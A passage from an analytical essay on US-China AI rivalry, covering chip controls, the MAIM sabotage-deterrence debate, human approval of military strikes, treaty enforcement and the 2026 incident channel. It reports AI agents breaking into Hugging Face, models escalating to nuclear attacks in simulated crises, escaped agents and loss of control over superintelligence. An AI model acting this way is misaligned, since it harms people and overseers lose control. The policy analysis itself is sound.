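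AI depends on a similar hub, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. In November 2026 the US government tried to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China can apply pressure too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

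Such threats work only while the other side lacks an alternative, and using them encourages it to build one. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was developing its own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

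### Deterrence by sabotage

Withholding chips only slows a rival down. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that if states thought a rival was about to build superintelligence, they would threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. The rival might be able to use the machine to dominate every other country, or it might lose control of the machine, which could then destroy them all. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack.

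Intelligence agencies would watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing this at once. A state that detected a rival's recursion could start by secretly interfering with the training of a model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

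*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy to attack. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

In theory, the threat of sabotage restrains every state because all of their projects are vulnerable to it. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start it, and less reason to fear that another state will finish first. States would therefore have to keep their projects vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last some years, until states could agree on one that is easier to verify.

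### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the reasoning for a state that is considering a first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than

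(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If π is 0.1, D is 1,000 and I is 10, victory has to be worth more than 9,100 for an attack to be worthwhile. Doubling D raises this to 18,100, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence lacks this deterrent. Holding back doesn't make a state safe, because a state that loses the race cannot retaliate and also suffers if the winner loses control of its machine.

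Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme doesn't need retaliation, because rivals would strike before the project succeeded. But the rivals would have to notice in time. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, partly because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Companies automate AI research gradually, and David Abecassis warns in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a state could do it in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The state might not even be aiming for a recursion, since a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy will usually know less than they do.

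According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because potential attackers may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas Abecassis thinks it might take days or weeks. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would make thresholds easier to monitor. MIRI's essay calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

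It is also unclear how much sabotage could achieve. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if they notice after a week that someone has corrupted it, they lose about a week's work. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

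A delay may not be enough to deter a state that expects an enormous prize. Let G be the gain from finishing the project, c its cost and p the probability that sabotage stops it for good. The project is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × G > c

If the gain from a project is 100 times its cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to make the project a bad bet. If rivals would also do other damage worth 30 times the cost, whether or not the sabotage worked, that threshold falls to 69 per cent. Rivals therefore have a reason to threaten much more than data centres. The threshold might be lower for a cautious government and higher for one that thought its survival depended on winning.

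Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on protection instead of research. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that good protection could make things worse. If projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Some of the repairs OpenAI made during its September pause were plainly desirable, but they would also keep a foreign saboteur out.

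In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. They also doubt that a rival would give in, since it loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger, and that without agreed steps states would be more likely to strike early and hard. They are right that states would have a motive for sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But they also want governments to accept that building superintelligence alone could count as an act of war, and governments that accept this will find it easier to justify an attack based on a mistake.

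Critics have suggested less confrontational alternatives. Two RAND papers recommend making societies more resilient, so that a state can tolerate a rival's lead without feeling that it must attack. They are Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which also recommends mutual restraint. Abecassis would set the threshold earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than a change in how a company does its research, but an earlier threshold would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

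### Removing people from military decisions

Competition can also weaken each side's control of its own weapons. Suppose an army requires an officer to approve each strike, which takes two minutes, while its enemy could automate the decision and fire within ten seconds. If the army expects the enemy to automate, it may do the same, for fear of losing its weapons before it can use them. The enemy may automate for the same reason. Once both have done so, neither has gained an advantage, and no officer is in place to stop a mistaken strike.

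Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect commanders to come under this kind of pressure, because keeping people in charge of a slower system may look irresponsible. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm instead of reporting an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

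Suppose two countries each get one convincing false alarm a year, and officers like Petrov reject 95 per cent of them. Together the countries would launch a mistaken attack about once in ten years, instead of twice a year without the officers. An officer with ten seconds to decide would probably reject far fewer alarms than one with ten minutes, so a rule that a person must approve each attack achieves little if that person has no time to think.

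Language models have not shown Petrov's caution in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five models made decisions for imaginary countries. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and the opponent backed down after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and other nuclear-level actions. These experiments involved no real weapons, and a model may play a game more recklessly than it would advise a real government. The results are still a reason not to assume that a machine will hesitate where people have.

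Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should want its enemies to keep people in charge, because an enemy's officers are less dangerous than an enemy's uncontrolled machines. They propose that governments agree which parts of a military AI system inspectors may examine, such as its code, training data and records of use. They also propose studying whether limits on computing power could work for military AI alone, which might avoid much of the harm to civilian research. Governments should set up ways to explain AI accidents to one another before they deploy autonomous weapons.

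The main difficulty with a treaty requiring weapons to wait for human approval is verification. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can show whether a weapon will wait for human approval, and an army could change the software after the inspectors had left. For some weapons, a switch that a person must close by hand would be easier to inspect than software, but it would not suit a drone that has to keep working after it loses radio contact.

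Governments may also refuse inspections that could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the political conditions are poor. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Backing a treaty with force

A treaty banning dangerous AI would need a way to deal with countries that refused to comply. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and said that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

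Whether this is reasonable depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity. The expected loss would be 2.5 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, the attack would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. A strike that delayed one project by a few months probably wouldn't do that, even if one shared Yudkowsky's fears, unless people used those months to reach an agreement.

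Bombing can also make a programme harder to find. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret programme. UN inspectors uncovered and dismantled it after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it was still hiding weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles. The inspectors had done more to disarm Iraq than the bombing had, though they could work there only because Iraq had lost a war.

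Inspectors could check chips and training runs before anyone considered an airstrike, and a country that blocked them could lose its supply of new chips and spare parts. This would give the country time to correct a misunderstanding and give others better evidence if it was cheating. Because these steps work slowly, the treaty would need to set its limit well below the point at which a model becomes dangerous. They also would not settle what to do if the violator was a superpower such as the United States or China, which other countries could hardly threaten to bomb as they could a small state.

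### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

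Such a channel could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Hugging Face did not learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible for its break-in until four days after announcing it. If the agents had crippled a Chinese hospital instead, officials in Beijing might have spent those days planning their response. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A real attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident, so a government might need to hand over records it would rather keep secret in order to be believed.

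In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

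Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a person involved, AsiaOne reports. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to cover more. But Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and only of "major military actions" at another. The terms he described also did not include a way for either country to check that the other was complying. The new American restrictions on chips took effect on the day the two presidents met.

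### When force restores control

Force can restore control over a machine that no longer follows anyone's instructions. For example, if police shut down the servers an escaped AI agent is running on, people can again decide what happens on those computers. They benefit only if they can do without whatever else the servers were providing.

Cutting a country off from chips or payments moves decisions from one capital to another, as happened with Iran's banks, without making the technology easier to govern. Sabotage has the same effect if the attacker continues its own project. If the United States wrecked a Chinese laboratory and then built the same machine, humanity would face the same danger from a different owner. Mutual sabotage could give people more control if both projects stopped long enough for the two governments to agree on limits. Enforcing a treaty could also do so if inspectors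 were allowed into the enforcer's data centres too.

Capturing a rival's AI might leave the winner with less control than the loser had. The people who built it might flee or refuse to help, and the winner would have to supervise a model it had not trained or tested. The winner would also have a reason to put the model to work quickly, before the loser could recover.
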